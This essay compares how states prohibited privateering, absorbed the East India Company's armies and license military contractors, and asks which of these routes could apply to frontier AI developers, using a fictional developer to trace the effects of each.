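# Prohibition, absorption and licensing as state options toward frontier AI developers

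## The three routes and what each one changes

States have often left armed force in private hands and later dealt with it in one of three ways. They prohibited it, as the European powers did with privateering in 1856. They absorbed it, as Britain did with the East India Company's army after the Indian rising of 1857. Or they licensed it, as many governments do with military contractors today. Several writers on AI now argue that the companies building the most capable models are becoming powerful enough to pose the same problem. Whether any of these responses suits those companies depends on how it changes who owns the capability, who decides on its use and who else may have it.

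### The private holders

A privateer was a privately owned warship that a state commissioned to capture enemy shipping for profit. Without the commission, or letter of marque, the same captures were piracy. Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) dates the first privateering commissions to 1243, when Henry III of England issued them and reserved half the proceeds for himself.

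A chartered company was a trading company to which a state granted a monopoly, and often the right to raise troops and govern territory. The English East India Company's charter of 1661 let it make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. The company's army grew to about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, according to The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026).

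Military contractors are present-day firms that sell armed protection, training or other military services, and they vary widely. Brailey's *Conceptualizing private military and security companies* (2026) sorts them statistically and rechecks earlier findings on how contractors affect the ending of wars. Security companies accounted for most of those findings, while the effects of military companies were more ambiguous.

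A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few of them, which makes the field fairly easy for legal authorities to observe, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are examples, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites the Pentagon's awards to all four as a sign of military interest in their work. A developer's central asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Many developers keep theirs on guarded servers and sell access, but anyone can download the weights of open-weight models.

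Commercial demand drives AI, whereas the Pentagon was the main or only customer for stealth technology and satellite positioning in their early decades (*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, 2025). A state has less influence over a supplier when it is one of many customers.

### Why writers compare them

The East India Company is the favorite parallel. William Dalrymple, who has written four books about it, makes the case in an essay syndicated in DT Next as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. He points to the technology giants' market value, their lobbying and their part in the war in Ukraine, where Elon Musk declined in 2022 to enable Starlink satellite coverage near Crimea and reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian drone operation. Dalrymple likens that choice to the company's directors deciding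 in London which Indian ruler to fight. He concedes that today's giants have no standing armies and have conquered no territory, which weakens the parallel considerably, because an army and a territory were what the Crown took over. Much of his evidence also concerns satellites, cloud contracts and campaign money, and little of it concerns frontier models in particular.

*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the parallel to AI laboratories. It argues that countries unable to audit, copy or refuse a laboratory's models come to depend on them, and that this dependence turns into power to set norms. The argument is less relevant to a developer's home government, which could prohibit, absorb or license the firm, than to the countries that buy the models.

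A narrower argument starts from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose, and when the company kept refusing, it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats the dispute as a question of whether a private company has the authority to withhold service from the state for uses the state has determined to be lawful. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* (March 2026) argues that if AI comes to matter as much as nuclear weapons, the United States cannot tolerate an independent power base built on it, and Anthropic must accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove its chief executive. The essay grants that current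 models do not rival the US military, so its argument depends on a forecast that AI will become far more powerful.

*Could a company overpower nations* describes two ways in which that forecast could come true. In one, the police and army come to rely on one company's AI, which is loyal to the company. In the other, the company keeps its best systems to itself and uses them to design weapons. Both depend on AI improving very fast while one firm stays ahead.

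All of this calls for caution. *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (Egloff, 2015) compares present-day hackers with privateers, but warns that a misleading analogy can do serious harm because it tends to suggest a ready-made policy. Egloff's example is the American leaders who reasoned about Vietnam from the Korean War.

### The routes defined

Under prohibition, the state bans private holding or use of a capability but does not take over the holders. Under absorption, the state takes over the private holders' people, assets and command. Under licensing, private holders keep the capability but need state permission, on conditions the state can enforce or withdraw.

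Prohibition takes two forms. Reservation to the state bars private parties from a capability that the state keeps for itself, as when states ended privateering but kept their navies. A capability ban bars everyone, including the state, from building or using a given capability. In AI, it might cover superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks) or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

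Reservation makes the state the sole holder of the capability and so widens its advantage over everyone in its territory. A capability ban makes the state give up something it could have had, and leaves it weaker against any foreign state that has not joined the ban. Reservation can satisfy someone who worries about corporate power. It does little or nothing for someone who fears the technology itself or the government, and may make things worse.

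The routes can also follow one another. A letter of marque was a kind of licence. Owners usually had to post a bond, and public warships could inspect the commission. Thomson describes a broad sequence in which states exploited private violence, then tried to regulate it, and banned it when regulation failed. Nobody planned this sequence, and on Thomson's account each practice ended for its own diplomatic reasons, so it is weak evidence that licensing must give way to a ban.

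Two terms from AI policy overlap with these definitions. Soft nationalization is growing state control over private developers without state ownership. It is not absorption, because the developers keep their staff and assets, but it overlaps with licensing when the state exercises control through permission it can revoke. A joint government project is a single state-led or multi-state effort that pools developers' staff, computing power and models. It amounts to absorption only if these resources and command over them both pass to the state.

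### Decision authority, allocation and ownership

Thomson distinguishes three senses in which a state can "control" organized violence. Decision authority is the right to decide when and against whom to use a capability. Allocation is how force reaches its users, either by command for political or ideological reasons or through the market for payment. Ownership covers labor, including officers and technical skill, and property, meaning arms and money.

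The book's table has eight boxes and never combines all three dimensions. Half of the boxes cross decision authority with allocation, which distinguishes a state that lends troops to an ally from one that leases them out. The other half cross decision authority with ownership. A standing army has state authority and state ownership, a privateer has state authority and private ownership, and a pirate has neither state authority nor state ownership. The book discusses chartered companies at length, but its table has no box for them or for contractors. In the table below, only the privateer's authority and ownership come directly from Thomson's table. The other entries extend the scheme, and those for frontier developers do so by analogy, since a model is not in itself an armed force.

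| Holder | Decision authority | Allocation | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privateer | State | Market: captured ships were the pay | Private |
| Chartered company with an army | Company, under powers in its charter | Mixed: the company commanded its troops, but hired and used them for gain | Private in the Dutch case, largely so in the English; French and Portuguese companies were in effect state enterprises |
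| Military contractor | The client, often a state | Market: a fee | Private |
| Frontier developer | Disputed between company and state | Market: paid access | Private |

If classified only by authority and ownership, the Dutch or English company would fall in the same box as a pirate. Its charter distinguished it from a pirate, but the table doesn't show whether an actor had a state's permission. Permission is separate from authority, since a state can permit a company to act and still let it choose its wars.

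Privateers and state-hired contractors have the same entries in every column, yet states abolished privateering and license contractors. The dimensions are therefore useful for describing what a route changes, but they are not enough on their own to predict which route a state will take.

The developer's row needs a qualification, because developers so far have much less decision authority than the parallel with the East India Company suggests. Anthropic claimed a veto over certain uses of its models, and Musk's refusal over Crimea was also a veto. Neither was a power to start a military operation, which the Company's charter granted. The precedents for ownership also conflict. By Thomson's account, states ended private ownership of armies but not of armaments. A trained model is property, as armaments are, but it does work that only skilled people used to do. The precedent for armies therefore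 points toward ending private ownership of models, while the precedent for armaments points toward allowing it.

### One developer under each route

Suppose a fictional developer, Halden, has the leading model and several thousand staff, and its only close rival is another fictional developer, Corvey. The government adopts one of the three routes overnight.

| Route | Who owns the weights | Who decides on release | Who employs the staff | What Corvey may do the day after |
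|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation to the state | Halden, if the rule bars only use; no private party, if it bars holding | The state, for models of its own | Halden | Sell only models below the legal line |
| Capability ban | Halden, but nobody may run them | Nobody: release is unlawful | Halden | Sell only models below the line, and government laboratories face the same limit |
| Absorption | The state | The state | The state | Carry on, unless a separate rule stops it |
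| Licensing | Halden | Halden, if the state permits | Halden | Apply for a licence on the same terms |

Reservation does not give the government Halden's model. If the government has nothing comparable, no one can lawfully use the capability until the state builds its own or hires people who can. Privateering shows how much states can differ in what they already have. English privateers supplemented a navy, while for France, as Thomson puts it, they were the navy. If the law also makes Halden hand over the weights, the measure has begun to turn into absorption.

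Absorption gives the state the weights immediately, but the staff can still leave. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, discusses tacit knowledge, the unwritten part of a skill, which staff take with them when they resign. Corvey can hire those people and may become the leading private developer within months, so a government that wants to be the only holder must also add a reservation that binds Corvey. Seizing weights, unlike seizing a warship, may not deprive the owner of them, because there may be other copies. If Halden had released an open-weight model, absorption would give the state little beyond staff and computers.

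Licensing formally changes the least. Its effect on Corvey depends on whether a firm may keep running its existing model while it waits for an answer, which the definition leaves open. Licensing also gives the state less power than it may seem to, because it lets the state refuse permission, while the Pentagon wanted the power to insist on uses of Anthropic's AI. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, the government was working on purchasing rules under which a company that sold it AI could never withdraw permission for lawful uses. Such a term would transfer authority over government uses to the state, while Halden kept its weights and staff and Corvey kept its business. This is soft nationalization, which an ordinary licence would not achieve.

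### Two borderline cases

Suppose the government buys a tenth of Halden's shares, without voting rights. This stake fits none of the three routes. Absorption requires people, assets and command to pass to the state, and here none of them does. The company still owns the weights, and the state owns a claim on the company's profits. Licensing requires a permission that the state can withhold, which a shareholder without votes does not have. Henry III had a similar claim to half of his privateers' takings, and it did not make the ships his. A state can also control permission without taking a share. In 1544 Henry VIII let privateers keep everything they took, but they still needed royal authority to sail against the French. If the government's shares came with a veto over releases, the state would have the kind of power a licensing authority has, even if the arrangement were not formally called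 licensing.

If the government licenses only Halden, this is licensing for Halden but prohibition for Corvey, which loses the capability without being taken over by the state. It is not reservation to the state, because the capability stays in private hands. Chartered companies had much the same arrangement, and the Royal Navy seized the ships of merchants who breached the East India Company's monopoly.

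By definition, Halden's arrangement counts as licensing only while the state can enforce or withdraw its conditions. Once Corvey has closed, revoking Halden's licence would leave the government with no supplier. If the government is unwilling to revoke the licence for that reason, Halden has a monopoly and the state has lost its control. Critics urged Britain almost from the start to assert its sovereignty over what the mercantile companies held, but according to Thomson, that took two hundred years.

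## Prohibition: how privateering was abolished

The European powers abolished privateering in 1856, ending a fairly strict licensing system enforced by courts. The War of 1812 illustrates that system well, because American privateering peaked during the war and Congress put most of the rules for it in a single statute.

### How the licence worked

Congress declared war on Britain on 18 June 1812, and the same act let the president issue letters of marque against British ships and goods. Eight days later, Congress set the conditions for these letters in *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*.

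An owner who wanted a commission applied in writing, giving the ship's name, size and armament, the name and home of every owner, and the intended size of the crew. The owners and captain then posted a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 for a ship with more than 150 men. At least two people with no stake in the ship had to guarantee the bond. The owners could lose it if the crew broke American law, a treaty or the president's instructions, or if they failed to pay for damage the ship had done unlawfully. A court could also sell the ship to pay a judgment. Britain required bonds too, of £1,500, or £3,000 for crews of 150 or more, according to *Overseas Trade and the Decline of Privateering* (Hillmann and Gathmann, 2010). Fitting out a typical American privateer cost about $25,000, according to *Privateers! Their History and Future* (Tabarrok and Nowrasteh, 2015), so the smaller American bond was a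 fifth of the investment.

The president issued sailing instructions and could revoke any commission at will. Each captain kept a daily journal of ports, prizes and anything he learned about enemy forces. He handed it to the customs collector under oath when he returned to an American port. He could not sail again until an officer had certified that the crew and guns matched the commission. Navy captains and American consuls abroad could demand the same papers. A captain who falsified or withheld them faced a $1,000 fine, half of which went to the informer.

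A captured ship did not belong to the captor until a court confirmed that it was a lawful prize. The captain had to bring it into a port in America or a friendly country and get that ruling before unloading anything. If he had taken the ship without just cause, the court could order its return, and if he had lacked even probable cause, it could award damages against the privateer's owners and captain. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh report that one court rejected the first two American prizes of the war because the captured skippers had not had a chance to learn that the war had begun.

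Once a court had condemned a prize, a federal marshal auctioned it. From 1813, *An Act in addition to the act concerning letters of marque* required him to do so within sixty days. The owners and crew divided the proceeds according to any agreement they had signed. Without one, half went to the owners and half to the crew. Two percent of the net sum went into a fund for the wounded and for the widows and orphans of the dead.

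The *Comet*, which belonged to a group of Baltimore investors, received its commission three days after the June act and took its first prize four weeks later. When it captured the *Hopewell*, its captain held sixteen shares and an able seaman two. Duties, taxes and auctioneers usually took half of a prize's value, but the seaman's two shares still paid $210.78, about seven months' wages. But according to Bainbridge's *The Law and Economics of An Act to Encourage Privateering Associations*, an estimated 73 percent of the privateers commissioned in 1812 failed to make a profit.

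A captain far from a friendly port could avoid the prize court by ransoming a captured ship, releasing it in return for a promise of payment. The *Comet*'s captain did this at least four times, for $5,000 each. Ransoms let privateers stay at sea longer, but they made it easier to conceal prizes, and neutral owners often paid rather than fight for their ships in court. Britain began restricting ransoms in 1744 and had outlawed them by the time of the American Revolutionary War, as Hillmann and Gathmann recount.

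### The bargain of 1856

The treaty that abolished privateering was mostly about neutral trade. Britain and France had long followed opposite rules on what a warship or privateer could seize. Britain judged cargo by its owner, so it seized enemy goods on neutral ships but spared neutral goods on enemy ships. France judged cargo by the ship's flag, so it spared enemy goods on neutral ships but seized neutral goods on enemy ships. Neutral merchants could therefore lose out under either rule.

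When Britain and France went to war with Russia as allies in 1854, they needed a common practice. Each dropped the half of its rule that hurt neutrals, and both announced that they would not commission privateers. Crawford, a historian at the US Navy's history command, says they made these choices to accommodate Sweden and Denmark and conciliate the United States. The British government particularly hoped that the United States would then keep Russian privateers from using American ports and recruiting American sailors.

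After the war, the powers that met at the Congress of Paris made the arrangement permanent. Their *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* of 16 April 1856, usually called the Declaration of Paris, contains four rules:

1. "Privateering is, and remains, abolished."
2. Enemy goods on a neutral ship are safe from capture, unless they are contraband (war supplies).
3. Neutral goods on an enemy ship are safe too, with the same exception.
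4. A blockade is binding only if the blockading force is strong enough really to prevent access to the coast.

The second rule was Britain's concession. Britain had the strongest navy, so it had gained most from the right to take enemy cargo from any ship. Now an enemy could keep trading by moving its goods onto neutral ships. According to Lemnitzer (2013), in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, historians had no convincing explanation for why Britain agreed. He argues that the Declaration was a package deal in which Britain accepted wider neutral rights in return for the end of privateering.

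The terms on which other states could join made the package effective. Britain, France, Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire signed at Paris and invited every other state to accede. A state had to take all four rules or none, and the rules applied only between states that had joined. Crawford counts forty-five adherents in the end. Many were small countries that could not afford a large navy in peacetime and would have liked to keep privateering in reserve. They accepted the ban to get secure neutral trade, which they valued more, as Yeneroğlu and Budak (2024) explain in *American Foreign Policy and the Maritime Declaration of Paris (1856)*.

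Lemnitzer argues in *Power, Law and the End of Privateering* (2014) that the real target of the ban was the United States, according to Hattendorf's 2015 review of the book. Britain and the United States had the world's two largest merchant fleets, and war between them was a real possibility. The US Navy was small and weak, but American merchant ships could easily become privateers and attack British trade worldwide. Privateering was the Americans' main weapon, though most other countries had largely forgotten it. In his account, Britain and its partners meant to isolate the United States until it accepted the ban.

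The ban could hurt the United States even if it never joined, because privateers depended on foreign ports. Under the act of 1812, a captain could take a prize to any friendly country. Lemnitzer argues that the Declaration closed most of the world's ports to privateers and so ended the practice. An American captain would have had to sail every prize home past the Royal Navy. French privateers had similarly lost much of their value in the Napoleonic Wars, when Britain blockaded French ports and neutral countries closed theirs.

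Lemnitzer drew on Austrian, British, French, German and American sources, so his claim about motive doesn't rest only on who benefited. The claim also fits with Crawford's emphasis on conciliating neutrals, because Britain could want American goodwill during a war with Russia and still want protection from American privateers in a later war.

### The American refusal

The United States had wanted the second and third rules for decades, but it refused to sign. President Franklin Pierce had given the reason in 1854, when Prussia suggested a general ban on privateers. If two countries with large merchant fleets went to war without privateers, and only one had a large navy, that country could still use its warships to capture the other's merchant ships, while its opponent would have little to send in return. Pierce's secretary of state, William Marcy, added that large permanent navies were expensive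 and dangerous to liberty, and that the United States would not accept a change in the law that forced it to build one.

In July 1856 Marcy made a counter-offer. The United States would give up privateering if the treaty also protected private property from navies. Under the Marcy amendment, the private property of a belligerent's citizens on the high seas would be "exempted from seizure by public armed vessels of the other belligerent", except for contraband. This would have outlawed nearly all capture of merchant ships at sea, by navies as well as privateers.

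In their earlier paper *Commerce and Crime*, Gathmann and Hillmann, the two economic historians of British privateering, model two trading states as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be richest if all their merchants traded, but each can gain by raiding the other, so both end up spending on attack and defense. Marcy's amendment was close to the cooperative solution, in which both sides stop raiding, but the Declaration took away only one way of raiding, the one the weaker navy relied on.

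The amendment had considerable support, including from France and Prussia, and a campaign by merchants in Bremen helped to bring Britain close to isolation, but Britain still resisted. In 1857 the next American president, James Buchanan, suspended the talks because the amendment would not have protected the United States from commercial blockades.

When the Civil War began in 1861, the Confederacy announced that it would use privateers against Northern shipping and issued letters of marque. Secretary of State William Seward then offered to join the Declaration without Marcy's amendment. He hoped the signatories would confirm that the Southern states were still part of the Union and therefore bound by the ban. Britain agreed but added that the accession would have no bearing on the "internal differences now prevailing in the United States". The foreign secretary, Earl Russell, later explained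 that the Confederacy was a belligerent that had not signed the Declaration, so it was within its rights to use privateers. Seward withdrew the offer.

No signatory broke the Declaration in this episode, but it was of little use to the Union. It obliged no one to suppress a non-member's privateers, and a rebel government could fall outside it. The American position also closely followed American interests. Now that the United States had a large navy and an enemy to blockade, it was ready to drop the principle on which it had refused to sign five years earlier.

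No treaty stopped the United States from commissioning privateers in its 1898 war with Spain, but it commissioned none, and by Crawford's account it had commissioned none since the War of 1812. It still offered prize money to the crews of its warships until Congress ended the practice in 1899. In December 1898 President William McKinley told Congress that the time had come to propose an international ban on capturing private property at sea, reviving Marcy's idea.

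The proposal reached a vote at the Second Hague Peace Conference in 1907. Of the forty-four states there, twenty-one voted for it, eleven voted against it, one abstained and eleven gave no answer. Britain, Japan, Russia and France were among the opponents, although France had favored Marcy's amendment half a century before. The conference did adopt a convention on merchant ships converted into warships. It required such ships to be under the direct authority of the state, commanded by a commissioned officer, crewed under naval discipline and included on the public list of warships. The American delegation refused to sign because the conference had not also protected private property, but nearly every other naval power ratified the convention.

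By then the refusal no longer served an obvious American interest. The country's merchant fleet had dwindled and its navy had grown, and naval strategists such as Alfred Thayer Mahan wanted to keep the right to attack enemy commerce. Crawford concludes that the government held to the old position mainly to avoid appearing inconsistent. It abandoned that position on 7 December 1941, when it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, and after that it had nothing left to bargain for. On 12 April 1961 President John F. Kennedy lodged the American ratification of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which uses the 1907 conference's definition of a warship. Hardly anyone noticed that the United States had thereby given up privateering by implication, nearly 105 years after the Declaration of Paris.

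### Why it ended

Privateering declined well before governments banned it. In Britain, the gap was about forty years. As a result, explanations for the end of privateering often address different events, with some explaining the decline and others the ban.

The best data on the decline come from Hillmann and Gathmann. They sampled 2,483 privateering voyages by taking every tenth entry in the surviving registers of British commissions from 1689 to 1815, then added the prize court's records, 1,080 prize values, and figures for trade and navy size. They found a decline in both private men-of-war, which put to sea to hunt for prizes, and armed merchant ships, which carried a letter of marque in case they met one.

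| War | Privateers, relative to the merchant fleet | Men-of-war, share of all privateers | Armed traders with letters of marque, share of merchant fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Revolutionary, 1775–83 | 36% | 30% | 28% |
| French Revolutionary, 1793–1802 | 18% | 12% | 16% |
| Napoleonic, 1803–15 | 9% | 9.7% | 8% |

One explanation for the decline of privateering is that merchants found more profitable uses for their ships. British overseas trade grew quickly after 1783, while French trade, the main source of prizes, collapsed. The expected revenue from a commission fell from £4,924 in the Seven Years' War to £237 in the Napoleonic War, in constant prices. In a regression across the war years, privateering fell when British trade rose and increased when there was more French trade to capture.

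Hillmann and Gathmann attribute 54 percent of the decline after 1783 to these changes in trade and 16 percent to the growth of the Royal Navy. The exact shares are doubtful, because the 54 percent comes from multiplying the changes in trade by coefficients that, elsewhere in the same draft, are measured in vessels. If they are measured in vessels here too, the result is a predicted fall of about 54 vessels, more than the actual fall of 40 in the sample. Trade may well still have mattered more than the navy, but the two are hard to separate because the navy was one reason trade became so profitable. In the same data, a larger navy is associated with fewer captures of British slave ships, most clearly after 1784.

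Other writers give navies the main role. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh argue that governments had licensed privateers because they could not afford enough warships, and that better tax systems removed that constraint. Technology also contributed. A few extra guns and men could turn an eighteenth-century merchant ship into a raider, but merchant ships could not be converted into the more specialized warships that came later. These changes explain why states could manage without privateers. They explain less well why states would forbid them, since a rich state with a strong navy could have kept the licences as a cheap supplement.

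Of the explanations for abolition, the difficulty of monitoring privateers bears most directly on licensing. Tabarrok stresses it for the American case in *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers*. A privateer's owners wanted rich and easy prizes, while the state wanted to damage its enemy without offending neutrals. Yeneroğlu and Budak give an example from the Seven Years' War. In 1758 Britain announced that it would no longer respect neutral ships carrying trade that France had closed to foreigners in peacetime. British privateers had previously brought 153 French and 35 neutral vessels before the prize courts; that year they brought in 128 French and 130 neutral ones. But the government had invited those captures, so they were only partly a failure of control. Monitoring was also a problem in the 1740s, when privateering was flourishing, so it cannot by itself explain the timing of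 the ban. It may help explain why governments took this work away from private captains but trusted naval captains with it, even though naval crews also received prize money.

The most convincing explanation for the ban itself is the interests of the great powers. After the battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Britain controlled the seas, its blockades did more damage than its privateers, and its growing trade gave other countries' privateers more to attack. Britain therefore stood to lose more from privateering than it gained, though it may have overestimated the danger. In the War of 1812, American privateers took more than a thousand British vessels, against about 250 for the US Navy, and pushed insurance rates as high as 30 percent, but they did not decide the war. The British took 1,407 American vessels and blockaded the whole Atlantic coast.

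Mabee (2009), in *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence*, objects to describing the abolition of privateering as states gradually taking force out of private hands. He criticizes Thomson for dividing state from private violence, which he considers anachronistic for a period when kings treated their states almost as personal estates. In his account, privateering belonged to an economy that combined plunder and commerce, and it lost its legitimacy as navies took over the protection of trade, trade monopolies gave way and industrial capitalism developed. His objection is a useful warning against treating privateering as a practice that states had merely failed to suppress. Governments promoted it while it suited them, and as late as 1814 New York passed a law to help investors form privateering companies.

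### What the ban left alone

The Declaration of Paris reserved raids on merchant ships to the state, and navies continued them. In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, between two of the original signatories, French warships hunted German merchant ships as far as American waters. German submarines attacked British trade in both world wars. A government could even keep using private ships if it met the 1907 conditions and put them under naval command. The abolition of privateering is therefore not an example of states giving up a capability themselves, which a ban on superintelligence would require.

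The leading signatories also gave up very little. Neither Britain nor France had issued a letter of marque in the Crimean War, and British privateering had been in decline since the 1780s. The United States, which still built its naval strategy around privateers, did not sign. Some smaller states did surrender an option they would have liked to keep, and they received neutral rights in exchange. But the powers that wrote the rule had already chosen to stop using privateers, so the Declaration is weak evidence that a treaty can stop states from using a weapon they still value.

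The ban has lasted, although the US Constitution still gives Congress the power to issue letters of marque. Crawford points out that a treaty does not remove this power, because a later act of Congress authorizing privateers would take precedence in American law. Members of Congress introduced at least three bills to use the power in 2025. Two representatives proposed the *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, aimed at drug cartels, in February, and Senator Lee introduced a Senate bill of the same name in December. The *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, introduced between the two, targets cybercrime and counts a foreign government as a possible "criminal enterprise".

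Lee's bill and the cybercrime bill would let the president commission private parties to seize people and property outside the United States. They keep the bond but let the president set its size, and they contain no equivalent of the journal, the inspections or the prize court. The president alone would determine who was a lawful target, a question that in 1812 went before a judge after every capture. By June 2026 neither the Senate cartel bill nor its House counterpart had left its first committee.

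## Absorption: how the Crown took over the East India Company's armies

The British Crown took over the East India Company's armies in 1858, after ministers had spent eighty-five years gaining control of the Company. Its property, debts and officials passed to the Crown with little trouble, but its European soldiers objected, and thousands of them went home rather than accept a new employer on terms they had not agreed to.

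### Control came before ownership

Parliament first intervened in 1773, when the Company was short of money and wanted a government loan. The Regulating Act of that year created a governor-general in Bengal and made the directors show ministers their letters from India on civil and military affairs. In 1784 Pitt's India Act added a Board of Control, appointed by the Crown, which could direct how the Company governed. The Board sent its orders on secret business, such as war, through a small committee of directors.

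An act of 1813 opened trade with India to other British merchants and left the Company a monopoly only in the China trade. An act of 1833 ended its trading. The Company then governed India as a trustee for the Crown, under the Board, according to an 1856 gazetteer on The Victorian Web. In 1853 Parliament took away the directors' right to hand out posts and opened the Company's civil service to competitive examination. Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858* describes the Company as greatly weakened by 1858.

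The state therefore gained authority over the Company's armies long before it owned them. Ministers had the legal power to direct the Company's wars from 1784, but the Company employed the soldiers until 1858. Control from London was loose in practice, because letters took weeks or months to reach Calcutta and a governor-general often had to act before instructions arrived. But by the 1850s the directors had little independent power and no business left to protect.

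The royal army and the Company's armies also worked closely together. *The Government of India*, written while the Company still ruled, notes that a general of the royal army commanded the Company's Bengal Army. Twenty to thirty royal regiments served beside it at the Company's expense. Chesney's *Indian Polity*, written about 1870 by an army engineer who had served in India, counts about 280,000 men in the Company's pay in 1857. About 45,000 of them were Europeans, and somewhat more than half of those belonged to the royal army.

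### The rebellion of 1857

In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Bengal Army rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. Chesney partly blames how the Company ran its regiments. Able officers left for better-paid staff and civil posts, so hardly any regiment had a dozen of its nominal twenty-five officers present. Indian soldiers were promoted purely by seniority, and commanding officers had almost no power to reward or punish. This insider's explanation leaves out the soldiers' own grievances. Some years later, a speaker in a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard mentioned two of these, the annexation of the kingdom of Oudh and the greased rifle cartridges.

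Sir Charles Wood, who became secretary of state for India in 1859, told the Commons in June 1861 that sixty of the Bengal Army's seventy-five regiments had mutinied and ceased to exist (Hansard). The Crown therefore took over only the armies of Madras and Bombay, the remnant of the Bengal Army, the new troops raised during the fighting and the Company's European troops. These were much easier to absorb because the mutiny had eliminated the largest and most dangerous part of the Company's force before the transfer.

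The rebellion also gave Parliament a reason to act, because a crisis on that scale made it hard to defend letting a former trading company govern an empire. The Company probably did not deserve all the blame, since ministers had supervised its policy for seventy years and a royal general had commanded the army that mutinied.

### What the Act of 1858 transferred

*An Act for the better Government of India*, usually called the Government of India Act, became law on 2 August 1858 and took effect thirty days later. It transferred the Company's territories and powers of government to the Crown. A single minister, the secretary of state, took over the powers that the Company's directors and the Board of Control had shared.

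The property clause gave the Crown the Company's land, money, stores and goods, along with the benefit of every contract. The Crown also took on the Company's debts and was bound by its treaties. Anyone with a claim against the Company could now sue the secretary of state in the same courts. The Act charged the debts to the revenues of India alone, not to British taxpayers, as it did the army's pay and the cost of the secretary of state's council.

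Shareholders kept their stock, and the Act preserved their dividend and the Company's right to demand that the government redeem it. The Company survived, with a smaller board, to manage its stock and dividends. The dividend came out of Indian revenues, so Indian taxpayers paid for the favorable treatment of British investors.

The Act also kept the people who knew how to run the business. The Company's London staff became the secretary of state's staff and kept their length of service and pension claims, and the Crown could compensate those it did not retain. The Company's directors chose seven of the fifteen members of the new Council of India from among current and former directors. Most of the first members had to have spent at least ten years in India. Existing orders stayed in force until someone changed them. In its farewell address, which *History of the Indian Navy* reprints, the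 Company boasted that the Crown would have no abler servants than those the Company had trained.

When Parliament transferred the armies, it put some limits on the state's new power in two clauses. If the government ordered the start of hostilities, the first clause required it only to tell Parliament afterwards, within three months or, if Parliament was not sitting, soon after it next met. The second required the consent of both Houses before the government could spend Indian revenues on military operations beyond India's frontiers, except to repel an invasion or meet another sudden emergency.

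The drafters tried to change as little as possible for the soldiers. The Company's forces became the Crown's "Indian Military and Naval Forces". Each man owed the Queen the service he had owed the Company, in the same territory, for the same term and with the same pay, pension and prospects of promotion. The Crown could set different terms only for later recruits. In effect, the Act treated enlistment like an ordinary contract that the Company could transfer to a successor. This settled the soldiers' legal obligations but did not guarantee that they would accept them.

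### The soldiers' protest

On 1 November 1858 the governor-general, Lord Canning, read out the Queen's proclamation at Allahabad and congratulated the Company's European cavalrymen on becoming part of the royal forces. Brereton points out in *The White Mutiny* that Canning spoke too soon, because a royal commission was still debating the terms on which they would join.

The men believed that a new employer meant a new enlistment. A recruit received a bounty when he enlisted, so they wanted either a fresh bounty or their discharge. A July 1859 newspaper in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition digital archive sympathized with their objection to being "turned over like a herd of horses". According to Hansard, Wood told the Commons that month that the claim was "totally unfounded" and that the men had forgotten their oath. He added that one soldier had dropped his complaint when shown the oath's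 wording.

General Sir James Outram gave the best account of the men's case, though he thought they had no legal right to what they wanted. He set it out in a minute of January 1860, which a member read to the Commons that summer and which is printed in Hansard. Outram recalled that while Parliament was still discussing the transfer, Lord Palmerston had treated it as obvious that the men could choose between discharge and re-enlistment. The government later refused them the choice and referred them to its lawyers, who advised that the men could not enforce their claim. Outram thought that many people in Britain and India found the moral claim almost irresistible. The government had a good legal argument, but it had led the men to expect more than the law gave them.

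*White mutiny*, Stanley's doctoral thesis on the Bengal Europeans, explains the protest by the kind of community these soldiers formed, with values and expectations that differed from those of the royal army. Ideas about rights and experience of civilian work also shaped the protest. This fits evidence cited in the same 1860 debate by Sir Edward Colebrooke, who opposed the government's plans for the army. He cited an officer's remark that many recent recruits came from a class accustomed to strikes. The protest was much like a strike, since the men were disputing the terms of their employment and did not try to overthrow anyone.

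The government gave way and let the men take their discharge. According to Hansard, a member of the Commons said on 5 August 1859 that he expected 6,000 or 7,000 men to leave and forty to face courts-martial. About 10,000 were eventually discharged. A magazine article from the period on Dickens Journals Online says that most of the local European force refused the new terms of service. The later speaker in Parliament complained that recruiting officers were waiting in Britain to enlist the men again. The state still wanted them as soldiers, so some of the cost of the dispute was avoidable.

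Wood described the final terms in an answer recorded in Hansard on 20 August 1860. The men had been free to take their discharge, and those who stayed received credit for two years' service and became ordinary soldiers of the Queen. Asked whether they got a bounty, he mentioned none. If the government had offered the same choice in 1858, it might have lost fewer men, though it would probably still have lost many who wanted to go home.

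### The end of the separate force

The men won their discharge by protesting, but the protest also helped to end their force. An 1859 law had allowed the government to raise a local force of 30,000 European troops, of the kind the Company had kept, according to another newspaper in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition. In June 1860 Wood asked Parliament to repeal it. From then on, the only European soldiers in India would belong to the regular British army.

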